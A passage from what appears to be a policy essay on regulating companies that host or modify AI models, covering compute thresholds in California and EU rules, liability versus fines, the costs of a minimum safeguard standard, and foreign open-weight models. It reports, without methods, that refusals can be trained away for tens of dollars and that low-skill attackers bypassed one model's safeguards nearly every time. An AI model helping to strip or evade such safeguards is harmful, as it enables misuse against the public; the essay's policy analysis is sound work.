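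California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has the same focus. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. A host that has not trained such a model does not have these duties, however many people use its service.

The EU rules cover some companies that modify models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company generally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, that means more than 10²⁵. Training away a model's refusals for tens of dollars uses far less. The threshold makes sense for identifying companies that build substantially new models, but it excludes the modification that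 matters most for misuse.

The computing power used to train a model is also an imperfect guide to what it can do. Ansari gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations that matches one trained with 10²⁶ because it spends longer on each answer. A deployer could therefore offer dangerous abilities with a model well below every threshold. Rules for deployers would work better if they depended on tests of what the whole service can do.

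Liability could reach careless deployers without a detailed rulebook, because victims could sue them for the harm they allowed. Ansari cites criticism that the AI Act leaves responsibility for harm at this stage largely unresolved. The larger problem is proof. Suppose a filter would cost a host $500,000 and prevent a crime that does $10 million of damage, but victims have only a 1 percent chance of tracing the crime to the host and winning in court. The filter then saves the host $100,000 in expected damages:

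0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

With these invented figures, the host is $400,000 better off without the filter, although installing it would save everyone combined $9.5 million. Open-weight models make tracing even harder, since several companies may have altered a model before it reached the attacker, and no one else has logs from a private copy.

A fine for failing a safeguard test avoids this difficulty because nobody has to connect the deployer with a particular crime. The card industry partly works this way, since its security rules apply to shops before any fraud happens. Liability would still be useful in the few disasters that investigators do trace to a deployer, particularly if it had ignored a well-known minimum standard.

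### What a common minimum would cost

The burden would be heaviest for small companies. Anthropic can employ people to build classifiers and read suspicious conversations, while a host with five employees can't. A wrapper could meet much of the standard by relying on the model developer's filters, and small hosts could use ready-made ones. Casper and colleagues report that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released safety filters alongside their open models. These filters are a good start, but attackers can get them too, as they can Llama Guard.

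A uniform rule would also burden the people using the models. AWS points out that filters can't distinguish a criminal from a police analyst reviewing threats, or from a health worker processing notes about a patient in crisis. Such analysts and health workers can now look for a provider whose filters suit their work, but a uniform rule could leave them with no alternative.

Some safety research also depends on open models. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the leading ones. Kuo and colleagues couldn't have tested TAR or SEAM without access to the weights, and FAR.AI used open-weight models to prepare its tests. A rule that prevented the open release of capable models would make weak safeguards harder to discover.

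Regulators can inspect how a developer trained a model without reading anyone's conversations, but monitoring misuse raises privacy concerns because it means looking at what people type. Ansari notes that the legal rules for such monitoring are much less developed than the technology. Filters that check each request immediately and keep no record of it are less intrusive, but they rule out stateful monitoring.

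A strict minimum could also strengthen the largest developers. The Minimal Standard consists of things that leading companies already do, so it is realistic, but those companies would have the least work to do. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power. If the companies that already comply write the next version, they may add requirements that are expensive for rivals and do little for safety.

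The best reply to most of these objections is to limit the rule to the most dangerous abilities. In the earlier example with Small, Medium and Large, suppose any model with a capability of at least 65 had to cost at least $14,000 to break. Small, with a capability of 40, would be exempt, so the task needing a capability of 30 would still cost attackers $50. Medium would have to improve its safeguards, which would raise the price of the task needing 65 from $5,000 to $14,000.

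The rule would be most useful when Small caught up. If an upgrade raised its capability to 70, its deployer would have to improve its safeguards before offering the new version, and the task needing 65 would still cost $14,000. Without the rule, the price would fall to $50. The rule would never require anything of most wrappers, older models and research projects. Somebody would have to test capabilities regularly, though, because a model can become more capable through fine-tuning or better tools without getting a new name. Ansari cites an argument by Williams and colleagues that voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers should come before direct regulation of companies that adapt models. That order might be sensible for ordinary adaptations, but it would leave out people who deliberately remove refusals.

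### Models beyond the reach of a rule

A national minimum doesn't bind a host in another country. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek apparently hadn't fixed a known weakness.

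American or European authorities could require hosts on their own territory to put filters around this model. But suppose a foreign host offers a model with a capability of 70 that costs $20 to break. Attackers who find it will pay $20 for the tasks that need a capability of 30 or 65, whatever the domestic rule. The task that needs 90 will still cost $500,000. The rule would still guard against misuse of abilities that the foreign model lacks, and it would stop people who don't look abroad.

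Ansari cites a similar warning that restricting open-weight models without also controlling the hardware they run on moves the risk elsewhere. Hardware controls might reach a large foreign host, but they would do little about a model small enough to run on a home computer. Governments could also agree on a common minimum standard for safeguards. FAR.AI offers its standard as a reference point, and Ansari suggests that countries could set up shared bodies to certify safeguards. China has some reason to take part, since criminals can use a weakly protected Chinese model against Chinese hospitals too. But no agreement could bring back copies that people have already downloaded.

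The remaining option against those copies is to protect the targets, as a hospital does when it fixes security flaws in its software. A bank that delays an unusual transfer gives the customer time to realise that the caller was a fraudster. The smallest organisations are often the least able to afford such measures. Protection can also depend on the least careful organisation. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce part of a dangerous virus, whichever model helped to design it, but the customer may then try a supplier that doesn't check.
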